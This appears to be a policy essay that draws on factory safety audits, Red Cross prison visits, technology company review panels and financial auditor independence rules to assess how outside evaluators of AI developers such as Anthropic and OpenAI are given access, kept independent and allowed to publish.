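On September 11, 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) confirms that the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory on August 20 under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, a nonprofit, owns the standard, and a related agency accredits the companies that certify factories under it.

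*Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that the certificate meant the factory had met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety. RINA therefore could not easily argue that fire exits were outside its scope. Instead, it said that the factory had complied at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards suggested conditions had changed substantially.

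That is possible, but it makes the certificate less valuable. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, that managers installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors visited. If he was right, the auditors may have accurately recorded safety equipment that was there only for their visit. The nuclear regulator's ban on announcing its inspectors guards against such staging.

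The audit may also have relied heavily on paperwork. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes SA8000 certification as the result of an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. Such an audit can miss a locked exit in a factory with an excellent evacuation policy. The Clean Clothes Campaign adds that a subcontractor carried out the audit for RINA, so buyers relied on auditors whom neither they nor the standard's owner had chosen.

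After the fire, both the factory's owners and its main customer, the German retailer KiK, cited the audits. The owners' lawyer used the certificate in their defence and called Ali Enterprises "a state-of-the-art factory that met international standards". KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) states that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained, and that KiK had placed its orders in good faith. KiK may well have believed this, but repeated audits that end when the findings disappear can also teach factory managers what auditors look for.

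In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson. It sentenced two former political party workers to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison, but did not sentence the owners. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* argues that the verdict ignores the industry's failures, and that the certificate had removed the incentive for both the owners and KiK to make the factory safer. The claim about incentives is a little too strong, since neither wanted a fire. But arson explains only how the fire started, and a computer simulation cited in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* indicates that the safety defects kept workers from escaping in time.

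### A building outside the auditors' scope

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before, and managers had ordered workers back inside. Auditors had checked at least two of its factories, Phantom Apparels and New Wave Style, against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an association of retailers and brands.

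The association replied that its audits covered working conditions and that it left checks of whether a building was sound to local authorities. TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had audited Phantom Apparels, likewise said that its task had not included the structure. This is a fair account of the contract. Auditors trained to check payrolls and working hours aren't qualified to judge whether a building's columns can support another floor.

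A worker or shopper who hears that a factory passed an audit will not think to ask which parts of the factory the auditor examined. Each audit could easily have carried a disclaimer on its first page saying that it covered only part of the factory, like the one expected of election observers who see only part of a vote. That might have led a buyer to ask who, if anyone, had checked the building. METR's forthcoming report on one OpenAI training run will need a similar disclaimer, because many people will read the report as a judgment of OpenAI as a whole.

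### The Bangladesh Accord

After the collapse, public anger fell mainly on the retailers that had bought from Rana Plaza. Short and colleagues recount that many of them signed a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their Bangladeshi suppliers. Brands and international trade unions concluded this agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, in May 2013.

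The Accord differed from ordinary audits in who controlled the inspections and what happened after them. Brands paid into a common fund according to how much they bought, and a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives ran the programme. The Accord's engineers inspected buildings, wiring and fire safety, and it published a report on each factory with a list of repairs and deadlines. If a factory refused to make them, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. Brands had to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, and unions could take a brand that broke its promise to binding arbitration.

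The inspectors still had no general power to close a factory. They could refer the most dangerous buildings to a review panel with government members, which could halt production. In other cases, they relied on the brands' commitment. An AI developer could make a similar commitment without giving its evaluator a veto, by agreeing in a contract to fix certain kinds of fault by a deadline and letting a third party enforce it.

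The programme eventually covered more than 1,600 factories. The first inspections found hazards throughout the industry, even though many of the brands had been auditing suppliers for years. By 2020 the Accord reported that factories had corrected more than 90% of these hazards, although many had missed their original deadlines. The unions also took two brands to arbitration, and one agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

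These results are impressive, but the Accord counted the repairs itself, and factories did not join at random. Bangladesh's government and a separate group of mostly American brands were also inspecting factories after the collapse, so the Accord can't take credit for all the improvement in the industry. The Accord's inspections also left out boilers until after July 2017, when one exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the programme, and killed at least ten people.

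## Red Cross visits to camps and prisons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, inspects prisons and camps with the permission of the government or armed group that runs them. It reports what its delegates find only to that government or group, whereas the Bangladesh Accord published a report on every factory its engineers inspected. The delegates can't free anyone, close a prison or discipline a guard.

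In 2004 the ICRC visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places, according to *Protection of detainees* (Aeschlimann 2005). The Geneva Conventions entitle it to visit prisoners of war and civilian detainees in wars between states. Elsewhere it has to persuade the authorities, who are much more willing to agree when it promises confidentiality. Aeschlimann, who headed the ICRC division responsible for this work, also mentions "the favourable image that often results" when authorities accept visits, so the ICRC knows that its presence can improve a jailer's reputation before it has found anything.

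### Theresienstadt, June 23, 1944

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in occupied Czechoslovakia where the Nazis held deported Jews. In *What did he really see?* (2026), an article on the ICRC's blog, the historian Daniel Palmieri reconstructs the organisation's visit from its archives.

Roland Marti, who led the ICRC's delegation in Germany, asked to enter the town in September 1942, and the Germans refused. This changed only after the German Red Cross went there in June 1943 and recommended a second inspection. Between autumn 1943 and summer 1944, the Nazi authorities postponed the ICRC's visit five times while they worked to "beautify" the ghetto. They gave permission on June 19, 1944, and the delegate arrived four days later.

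The Germans sent seven transports of inmates from the ghetto to Auschwitz between September 1943 and May 1944. They held these people there in a separate "family camp" created to mislead the outside world about the fate of deported Jews.

The ICRC sent Maurice Rossel, a young Swiss doctor, who went with two Danish officials. The Germans planned the visitors' route in detail and checked it several times beforehand, according to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*. They ordered prisoners to wear their best clothes and kept disabled people off the street.

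Rossel had about three months' practical experience and had never dealt with the Nazis' civilian prisoners. German officials stayed with him throughout. He could not walk where he liked or speak to any inmate except Paul Eppstein, the ghetto's Jewish elder, who gave a welcome speech. The officers disliked Rossel's camera but let him use it because they feared a ban would look suspicious. In his 38 photographs, adults appear only at a distance.

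Rossel used the report format he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps, with headings such as housing, food and medical care, and described conditions as acceptable. He also reported that nobody was deported from Theresienstadt to other places, which was false and which he could not have established from a guided walk.

The German authorities now had a favourable report from a neutral organisation. The report undermined a far more accurate account by two prisoners who had escaped from Auschwitz, and it misled the ICRC itself about the murder of Europe's Jews. Less than three weeks after the visit, the Germans closed the family camp. They killed about 14,000 of the 17,517 people they had held there.

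### Rossel's report and the ICRC's silence

The ICRC left the visit out of its 1946 report on its work in the concentration camps and continued to omit it for decades. In 1997 the French director Claude Lanzmann released a filmed interview with Rossel. The ICRC blamed Rossel for agreeing to the interview, and it agreed with Lanzmann that Rossel should have noticed and denounced the deception.

Rossel stood by his report. According to Oorlogsbronnen's *Maurice Rossel*, a summary of his interview with Lanzmann, he said the ICRC had to make the visit because it had been asking for so long. The ICRC could have refused, but an organisation that has spent two years requesting access will find it hard to turn down a visit on bad terms.

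Aeschlimann wrote in 2005 that Rossel had not realised what kind of camp he was in, but Palmieri argues that Rossel must at least have known the scene was staged. Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report, and he told his escorts with some sarcasm that he was surprised they had postponed the visit so often when everything seemed to be in order. Palmieri also believes that the ICRC expected the Germans to exploit the visit, that it sent a junior delegate because it wanted to protect his superiors and its chances of seeing other camps, and that it later made him a scapegoat.

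Palmieri may well be right, though some of his evidence is open to interpretation, such as a photograph in which part of a concert audience faces the visitors instead of the orchestra. In any case, irony did not help the prisoners. A government that cites a favourable report won't pass on its tone, so a delegate with doubts has to state them plainly.

### Five conditions for a visit

The 1929 Geneva Convention provided for private interviews with prisoners of war only "as a general rule". The 1949 conventions made the procedure for visits compulsory and added a right to visit civilian detainees. Aeschlimann says the visit to Theresienstadt in particular led to the compulsory procedure. Each of the ICRC's five main conditions for visits addresses something that went wrong there, though he doesn't trace each one to that visit.

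| Condition that the authorities must accept | Failure at Theresienstadt |
|---|---|
| Access to all detainees in the agreed category | The Germans kept disabled prisoners out of sight |
| Access to every place that detainees use | The Germans chose the route |
| Private interviews with detainees of the ICRC's choice | Rossel spoke to no inmate in private |
| Permission to repeat the visit | The Germans had to keep up the show for only one day |
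| A list of detainees, or permission to compile one | Rossel could not trace the people whom the Germans had deported |

Private interviews are especially important when the ICRC announces a visit in advance, because the authorities have time to improve appearances. Delegates choose the place, and they ask a detainee's consent before telling the authorities what he said. When they return, they can check whether anyone has punished him for talking. Apollo's interviews at OpenAI would fall short of this standard because OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may question.

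### Guantánamo Bay

In January 2002 the United States began holding suspected members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. Four delegates from the ICRC started visiting them on January 18 under the ICRC's standard procedures, which include private interviews (ICRC 2002).

American officials were already citing the ICRC's access. The State Department's *Treatment of Detainees in Guantanamo* (2002) contains answers prepared for spokespeople on January 15 to rebut allegations of inhumane treatment. One of the points was that the ICRC would inspect conditions. A week later, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld listed the ICRC's visits alongside warm showers and prayer mats, according to *Rumsfeld Defends Treatment of Detainees at Guantanamo Bay* (2002). "No detainee has been mistreated in any way," he said at the same briefing, according to CNN's transcript (2002).

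When a journalist asked in January 2002 whether the public would see the ICRC's findings, the State Department replied that they were confidential (*Questions Taken at 1/23/02 Daily Press Briefing*, 2002). By February, the department was also explaining that withholding such reports helps to preserve the integrity of the ICRC's work (*ICRC Report on Treatment of Detainees in Guantanamo*, 2002).

The officials were correct about the ICRC's rules and didn't misquote its findings. But someone who heard that the inspectors had arrived and that their findings were secret would probably assume they had found nothing terrible. When Rumsfeld spoke, the delegates had been at work for only four days.

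Dawn's *Red Cross to revisit Guantanamo* (2002) reports that the ICRC had visited 564 inmates at Guantanamo by the end of July. The ICRC publicly disagreed with Washington about the detainees' legal status but kept its findings on their treatment confidential. In November 2004, The New York Times published information from the ICRC's reports under the headline "Red Cross finds detainee abuse in Guantánamo".

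Visits to Guantánamo also couldn't show how the United States was treating prisoners elsewhere. A government can satisfy every condition at one prison while keeping the ICRC out of another. ICRC (2007) later described what fourteen men had told delegates about their earlier treatment in undisclosed CIA detention. According to Swissinfo, the ICRC accused the United States of torture in this report, which also leaked.

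### Abu Ghraib

In Iraq, the ICRC made about 29 visits to 14 places of detention between March and November 2003. In February 2004 it gave the American-led coalition a confidential report on the visits. The Wall Street Journal published long extracts on May 7, shortly after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison caused a scandal.

According to the leaked report, ICRC (2004), delegates visited the prison's isolation section in mid-October 2003 and found prisoners naked in empty, completely dark concrete cells. When they interrupted the visit and demanded an explanation, the intelligence officer in charge told them this was "part of the process". The ICRC concluded that interrogators systematically ill-treated prisoners they suspected of security offences or thought might have useful information. Some of the treatment was tantamount to torture, and the ICRC suggested that the coalition might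 be tolerating it.

The ICRC had been complaining privately for months, with some success.

| Confidential complaint in 2003 | What followed |
|---|---|
| April: the ICRC told a British commander's adviser about abuse at Umm Qasr camp | Interrogators there stopped the systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs |
| May: it sent a memorandum based on more than 200 allegations | The coalition removed wristbands marked "terrorist" from foreign detainees |
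| July: it detailed about 50 allegations at Camp Cropper | The coalition closed the intelligence section, and abuse of such prisoners there fell sharply or stopped |

These are the ICRC's own claims, and the intelligence section may have closed for other reasons. But the ICRC made them in a document it didn't expect the public to read, so it had little reason to boast. RFE/RL reported that the coalition had not acted on the ICRC's warnings. That is too sweeping for Iraq as a whole but closer to the truth at Abu Ghraib. The Pentagon decided to investigate only after a low-ranking soldier came forward in January 2004, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fox News (2015).

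The leaked report was also evidence that the coalition had received repeated warnings, which the photographs could not show. Senior American officials maintained that military leaders had not condoned abuse, and a photograph of a few guards doesn't refute this. The ICRC's *Iraq* (2004), a record of its press conference on the day of the leak, quotes its director of operations, Pierre Krähenbühl, as describing "a broader pattern and a system". He was still unhappy about the leak, and said the ICRC might have taken other measures if it had not believed its visits made a difference.

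### When the ICRC may speak publicly

The ICRC's confidentiality has limits. Under the guidelines in the ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), it depends on the authorities taking the ICRC's recommendations into account. The ICRC starts with private talks, and if these fail it can go further:

1. It can share its concerns in confidence with others who may influence the authority, mainly other governments.
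2. It can state publicly that its dialogue with the authority is going badly, without describing in detail what it has seen. One purpose is to prevent people from mistaking its silence for "tacit approval".
3. It can publicly condemn specific violations.

The ICRC can publicly condemn violations only if four conditions are met. The violations must be major, and either repeated or likely to recur. Delegates must have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources must have established them. Private efforts must have failed, and publicity must be in the interest of the people affected. ICRC (2013) adds that in exceptional cases the organisation may denounce major violations even without hope of a tangible result. It can also suspend its visits.

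The ICRC had similar rules during the Iraq war. By late 2003 its delegates had seen serious and repeated abuse for themselves, so the harder questions were whether private pressure had failed and whether publicity would help the prisoners. The Associated Press reported that the ICRC wanted to keep its findings confidential because it saw American officials making progress. That was a reasonable judgment about Umm Qasr and Camp Cropper, but it looks much too hopeful for Abu Ghraib.

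The ICRC requires authorities to keep its reports confidential. If a government publishes an incomplete or inaccurate version, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole report, which should deter governments from quoting only the praise. Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no right to publish the passages those companies redact.

In the Iraq case, a newspaper published the extracts, and accounts of the ICRC's response conflict. The Irish Times' *Red Cross reports 'widespread abuse' in Iraq* says the ICRC promised to release the full text, while The Washington Times (2004) reported that the ICRC did not intend to publish its findings. The Wall Street Journal soon posted the whole document anyway.

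The rule would not have applied to Rumsfeld's briefing, because he cited the visits without quoting any findings. The ICRC could have responded with a public statement about its dialogue with the government, but its delegates had only just arrived and could not say that dialogue had failed.

### Help for detainees and approval for jailers

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that visits help detainees whether or not the public learns anything. Delegates carry messages to families, have doctors examine prisoners and keep track of people who might otherwise disappear. Aeschlimann writes that detainees generally care more about not being abandoned than about publicity. Speaking out in one country could also lead other countries to deny the ICRC access. The ICRC warns of similar harm if warring parties come to believe that its findings will end up in court cases or public inquiries.

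However, governments get public credit for a visit while keeping its results to themselves. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the ICRC is right to stay silent, because it keeps its general files closed for 40 years and those with personal information closed for 60. If it misjudges a government, as it probably did at Abu Ghraib, the public may find out only through a leak.

On balance, the bargain is defensible for prisons, as long as the ICRC insists on its conditions and is willing to leave when private pressure fails. It suits AI evaluators much less if their main purpose is to inform the public.

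Even when its findings are confidential, the ICRC publishes where and when its delegates went, how many people they saw and whether they could talk to those people in private. Readers of such a notice about Theresienstadt would have learned that the delegate, Rossel, had not interviewed any prisoner in private.

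## Review panels appointed by technology companies

The Red Cross can stop visiting a prison if the authorities keep ignoring it. Outside reviewers of technology companies can also leave, and some have. In 2022 most of the ethics board at Axon, the American maker of the Taser stun gun, resigned after the company ignored its advice, and Axon paused the disputed project. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left a joint scheme for assessing internet companies in 2013, the scheme continued. DeepMind Health's reviewers did not resign in protest, but the company closed their panel when it reorganised.

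No law required these companies to admit reviewers, and none of the reviewers had a veto.

### Nine reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. DeepMind knew people would worry about Google having medical records, so it announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers at the same time as the unit.

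Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose the members of the company's health review panel himself. He said he had known none of them beforehand and wanted people "who could be angry and critical". The reviewers elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them a yearly budget of £50,000 and let them overspend it by about £9,000, according to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). They set their own agenda, hired experts without asking the company and signed no nondisclosure agreement. Their only duty was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in its contents. METR has never had such freedom to publish at Anthropic or OpenAI.

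The panel hired a security firm to test the app, the servers and the data centre, then published the firm's reports in full. The firm found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit. The business told him it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

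### The regulator's ruling on the Royal Free

The reviewers called DeepMind's use of the Royal Free's patient records the most important question they faced. They commissioned a legal opinion, which found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence. It also concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a "data processor", handling the records on the hospital's behalf. Any failure to meet data protection duties was therefore legally a matter for the hospital, and the reviewers declined to comment further.

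On July 3, 2017, two days before the panel's report came out, Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explains that the hospital had not adequately informed patients, who would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The ICO did not fine the hospital, but asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit that the ICO could publish.

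A letter quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman shows that the regulator agreed with the panel's lawyers about DeepMind's legal role. But someone who read only the panel's report would have learned that DeepMind was probably not to blame, and not that the trial had broken the law. The privacy campaigners at medConfidential compared the report to a child saying "It wasn't me! Ask my mum".

That criticism is harsh, because the panel had no authority over the hospital and did not want to prejudice the regulator's investigation. The panel could still have asked whether DeepMind should have accepted so many records, whatever the law said. After the ruling, DeepMind was blunter about its own conduct than the panel had been. It said "We got that wrong" and admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a well-known technology company.

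Journalists had also put pressure on DeepMind. After critical coverage that began with a *New Scientist* article in April 2016, the company and the hospital replaced their original agreement with a much better one.

### How DeepMind cited its reviewers

DeepMind cited the panel in its defence before the panel had published anything. In its reply to the regulator's ruling, DeepMind (2017) pointed out that it had invited "nine respected Independent Reviewers" to scrutinise it "long before any regulatory or media criticism". When the panel's report appeared, Suleyman and King (2017) stressed in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the reviewers had received "full access", which they called very unusual for a technology company.

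These statements were largely accurate, but they were used to claim credit for having a panel, regardless of what it found. Reviewers with access also did not necessarily understand what they were reviewing. Quartz reported that DeepMind's reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data.

DeepMind acted on much of the panel's advice. It dealt with the security weaknesses and did far more to involve patients and the public, which the panel's second report describes as the most radical change since its first report.

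### A panel that could not see its parent company

In that second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would stop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from ordering DeepMind Health to break its promises. The reviewers advised the unit to look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leaders or a decision by its owners. They also wanted it to clarify a promise that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud.

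The panel's terms also changed. Its members had found unpaid work unsustainable and proposed that DeepMind pay each of them £6,157 a year. A DeepMind executive would have the final say on new members. The reviewers would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that the company could respond. These changes made the panel slightly more dependent on DeepMind, though they did not give the company editorial control.

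Five months later, on November 13, 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. A spokesperson said the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future" because the work was becoming part of a global effort, according to a press report that BIIA reposted as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Unlike a listed company that changes its financial auditor, DeepMind had no duty to formally disclose that it had dropped its reviewers. Huppert writes that neither Google Health nor the rest of DeepMind has used an equivalent arrangement.

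The reviewers had warned about Alphabet's power, but they couldn't see what Alphabet was planning. Huppert explains that DeepMind could not tell them about some matters at Alphabet because they had signed no confidentiality agreement. METR has the opposite problem at Anthropic, where it sees a great deal but has to leave much of it out of what it publishes. DeepMind's reviewers might have done better to accept a narrow confidentiality clause, provided they could still say publicly that they knew something they could not publish.

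Huppert calls the result "a mixed bag". The panel improved how DeepMind Health operated, but it did not establish that the company deserved trust. Journalists used to sanitised reports sometimes treated the panel's modest criticisms as hints of something worse. Huppert also asks why the public should have accepted the reviewers as its proxies.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon's AI Ethics Board, a group of experts in technology, policing and privacy, had an early success in 2019, when it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon followed the advice. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members recalled that "for a time" they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions.

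In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a pilot programme for drones armed with Tasers. The technology site Input reported that police were to use the drones only where this might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted against the pilot. According to the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers*, the board noted that Axon had not considered all the possible safety risks.

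A few weeks later, after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, quotes him as saying, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality". Axon would place the drones in advance in schools and other likely targets, surrounded by live-streaming cameras. None of this had been part of the pilot. Members said they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

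On June 6 nine members jointly announced their resignations, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The board had 12 or 13 members, depending on the report, so at most four remained. Axon paused work on the drone. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) describes the pause as a response to criticism from Axon's own advisers. But people had also protested on social media, and EFF (2022), whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, thanked them as well.

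The resignations were effective partly because the dispute was easy to understand. Axon had asked its board for advice, then announced a plan to put armed drones in schools, which was more extreme than the proposal the board had rejected. Most of the board left at once, so Axon could hardly blame a single difficult member. Axon had also publicly committed to consulting the board, and after the resignations critics could hold that commitment against it.

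Axon also gave up little by pausing the Taser drone: an announcement and some development time, but no existing sales. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, said the company would not have had anything ready for a couple of years even on its own best timeline, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The same resignations might have achieved much less if the product had already been earning money, as an AI developer's main model does.

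Axon remained interested in drones after the nine board members resigned and could no longer advise it. EFF had called the plan thwarted only "for now", and Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a military drone maker.

### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008, after Yahoo gave the Chinese government data that led to the imprisonment of the journalist Shi Tao, and Google censored its Chinese search engine. Internet companies, human rights groups, academics and investors agreed on common standards for companies on privacy and free expression. Assessors examined each company's policies and how it applied them, including how it handled particular government demands. GNI's board, which includes company employees, then judged whether the company was keeping to the standards.

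In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US National Security Agency surveillance through and against internet companies. Companies had received secret orders that they could not legally discuss, even with other members of GNI. EFF resigned from GNI that October. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) wrote that it could no longer put its name to joint statements about systems that the companies could not describe honestly. It also doubted that audits of the companies, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments were doing in secret.

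EFF objected that an assessor could do everything correctly and still produce a misleading clean report, because the law kept the most important evidence out of reach. The letter did not accuse the companies of lying, and nobody at GNI had overruled EFF. ODIHR refused to observe Russian elections for a similar reason, because the limits would have kept it from doing its job. EFF resigned three months before the full report on GNI's assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo came out in January 2014, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014).

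Two more members left in 2016. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, a member since 2013, complained in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) that the board had "retreated" from checking whether companies complied with the standards. It also thought that GNI's budget, well under $1 million a year, was far too small for a global organisation. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2016), a founding member, resigned that July. GNI survived these departures and was still growing when the NYU centre left, with seven telecommunications companies joining as observers that week.

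### Leaving and staying

The three groups of outsiders had much the same formal power, but companies paid very different prices for ignoring or losing them.

| Body | What went wrong | What the outsiders could do | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's panel | The unit moved to Google despite the panel's worries about its owner | Criticise the move publicly | Some awkward press coverage |
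| Axon's board | Axon announced armed drones after the board had voted against a smaller pilot | Resign together and explain why | Public embarrassment and a paused project |
| GNI | Secret orders hid evidence from members and assessors | Leave one at a time and explain why | The loss of a respected critic's name |

Public withdrawal hurts a company only if it still wants the outsiders' approval. Axon still wanted it, at least in the week that members of its ethics board resigned. Google evidently did not need DeepMind's panel, so a threat by the reviewers to leave would have had little effect. The companies in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) could do without the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) because other human rights groups stayed.

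There is a good argument for staying, because an adviser who leaves gives up the chance to influence the next decision. Smith said it was "unfortunate" that the members had withdrawn before Axon had a chance to address their technical questions, though he had just gone ahead without them. Axon's board could not have kept face recognition off body cameras in 2019 if its members had refused to work with a weapons company. EFF accepted that other groups might reasonably stay in GNI, and credited such initiatives with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. Many companies now published reports on government demands.

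The argument for staying is weaker once a company has ignored both a formal vote and private pleas, because the members' names then lend credibility to decisions they oppose. Members who leave can also stay in contact with the company. EFF offered to keep working with the companies directly and to share what it learned "under our own name, with our own provisos".

If METR left Anthropic in protest, Anthropic would lose the only evaluator in its top tier, though it could still point to Accenture. OpenAI has four assessors, so it could more easily play down the loss of one. The four could make a departure more damaging to OpenAI by agreeing in advance which broken promises would make them all withdraw. They would need to announce the agreement before a dispute began, and each would have to be willing to give up its own access over OpenAI's treatment of another.

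## Independence rules for financial auditors and AI evaluators

Financial auditors probably work under more detailed independence rules than any other private inspectors. They need these rules because the companies they examine choose and pay them, as is also true of many AI evaluators. When an auditor leaves a company listed on an American stock exchange, the company has to report the departure and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. When most of Axon's ethics board resigned, by contrast, the public learned why because the members chose to explain.

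### The reasonable investor

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sets the basic test in its Rule 2-01. An auditor is not independent if it is incapable of "objective and impartial judgment" on the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it is incapable. The rule therefore requires independence in both fact and appearance, so even an honest auditor can break it.

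Because the imagined investor knows all the facts, an unfounded rumour does not disqualify an auditor, and an auditor can't pass by keeping a tie secret. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship or service does any of the following:

- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest;
- leaves the auditor checking its own work;
- has the auditor act as the client's manager or employee;
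- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

In 2004 a judge at the SEC barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking on new listed clients for six months because it had developed and marketed software with PeopleSoft while auditing PeopleSoft's accounts. Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools and also evaluates its models, would have trouble complying with the same independence rule.

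Outsiders would find it hard to apply the SEC's test to AI evaluators because they don't know all the facts. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant inside access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Five threats to independence

The international ethics code for accountants sorts the dangers into five kinds. The AI examples in the table are not part of the code.

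| Threat | How it affects an auditor | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor could gain or lose from the result | SecureBio hopes for more access from Anthropic, whose report it is reviewing |
| Self-review | The auditor judges its own earlier work | An evaluator helps design a safety test and later assesses it |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position | An evaluator also markets the developer's products |
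| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | An evaluator's staff used to work with the people they question |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor | An evaluator fears that the developer won't invite it back |

Accountants must reduce each threat to a level that a reasonable and informed third party would accept. If no safeguard can do this, they must refuse the work or stop doing it.

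The code also limits how much of an audit firm's fees can come from one client. If a listed company supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, another accountant has to review the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the client. Few specialised AI evaluators could meet such a limit if they charged for their work, because there are so few developers to work for. A Tech Policy Press article proposing a fund for independent assessments similarly warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

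METR avoids fees, but it still faces at least one other threat in the table. It worried about future invitations, which was a mild form of intimidation even though nobody had threatened it.

### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts every year. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

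In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, soon lost his role overseeing the account after Enron complained about him.

The $52 million from Enron was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 15% limit on fees from one client would not have helped. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge than to the firm as a whole. Rules on dependence therefore have to consider how much a client matters to the people who do the work. At Accenture, those people would be its subsidiary Faculty.

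Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Several of its rules match problems at Enron.

| Problem at Enron | Rule for auditors of listed companies since 2002 |
|---|---|
| Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit | The auditor can't keep the client's books, design its financial systems, run its internal audit or act as its management |
| Managers controlled valuable consulting work | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its pay and approves any other services |
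| Andersen had audited Enron since the 1980s | The lead partner must leave after five years and stay away for five |
| Andersen's staff moved into Enron's finance jobs | A firm can't audit a company whose top financial officers worked on that audit in the previous year |
| Accounting firms reviewed one another | A public board inspects the firms and can punish them |

The European Union went further by requiring its largest companies to change their audit firm, not just the partner, usually after ten years, though countries can allow longer. It also caps fees for permitted non-audit work at 70% of the average audit fee.

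The evidence that consulting fees compromise auditors is weaker than the Enron case suggests. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the reported profits. The same year, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Companies that need more consulting may also differ from others in ways that affect these results. The limits on consulting are still sensible because outsiders can hardly tell which auditors the fees have influenced.

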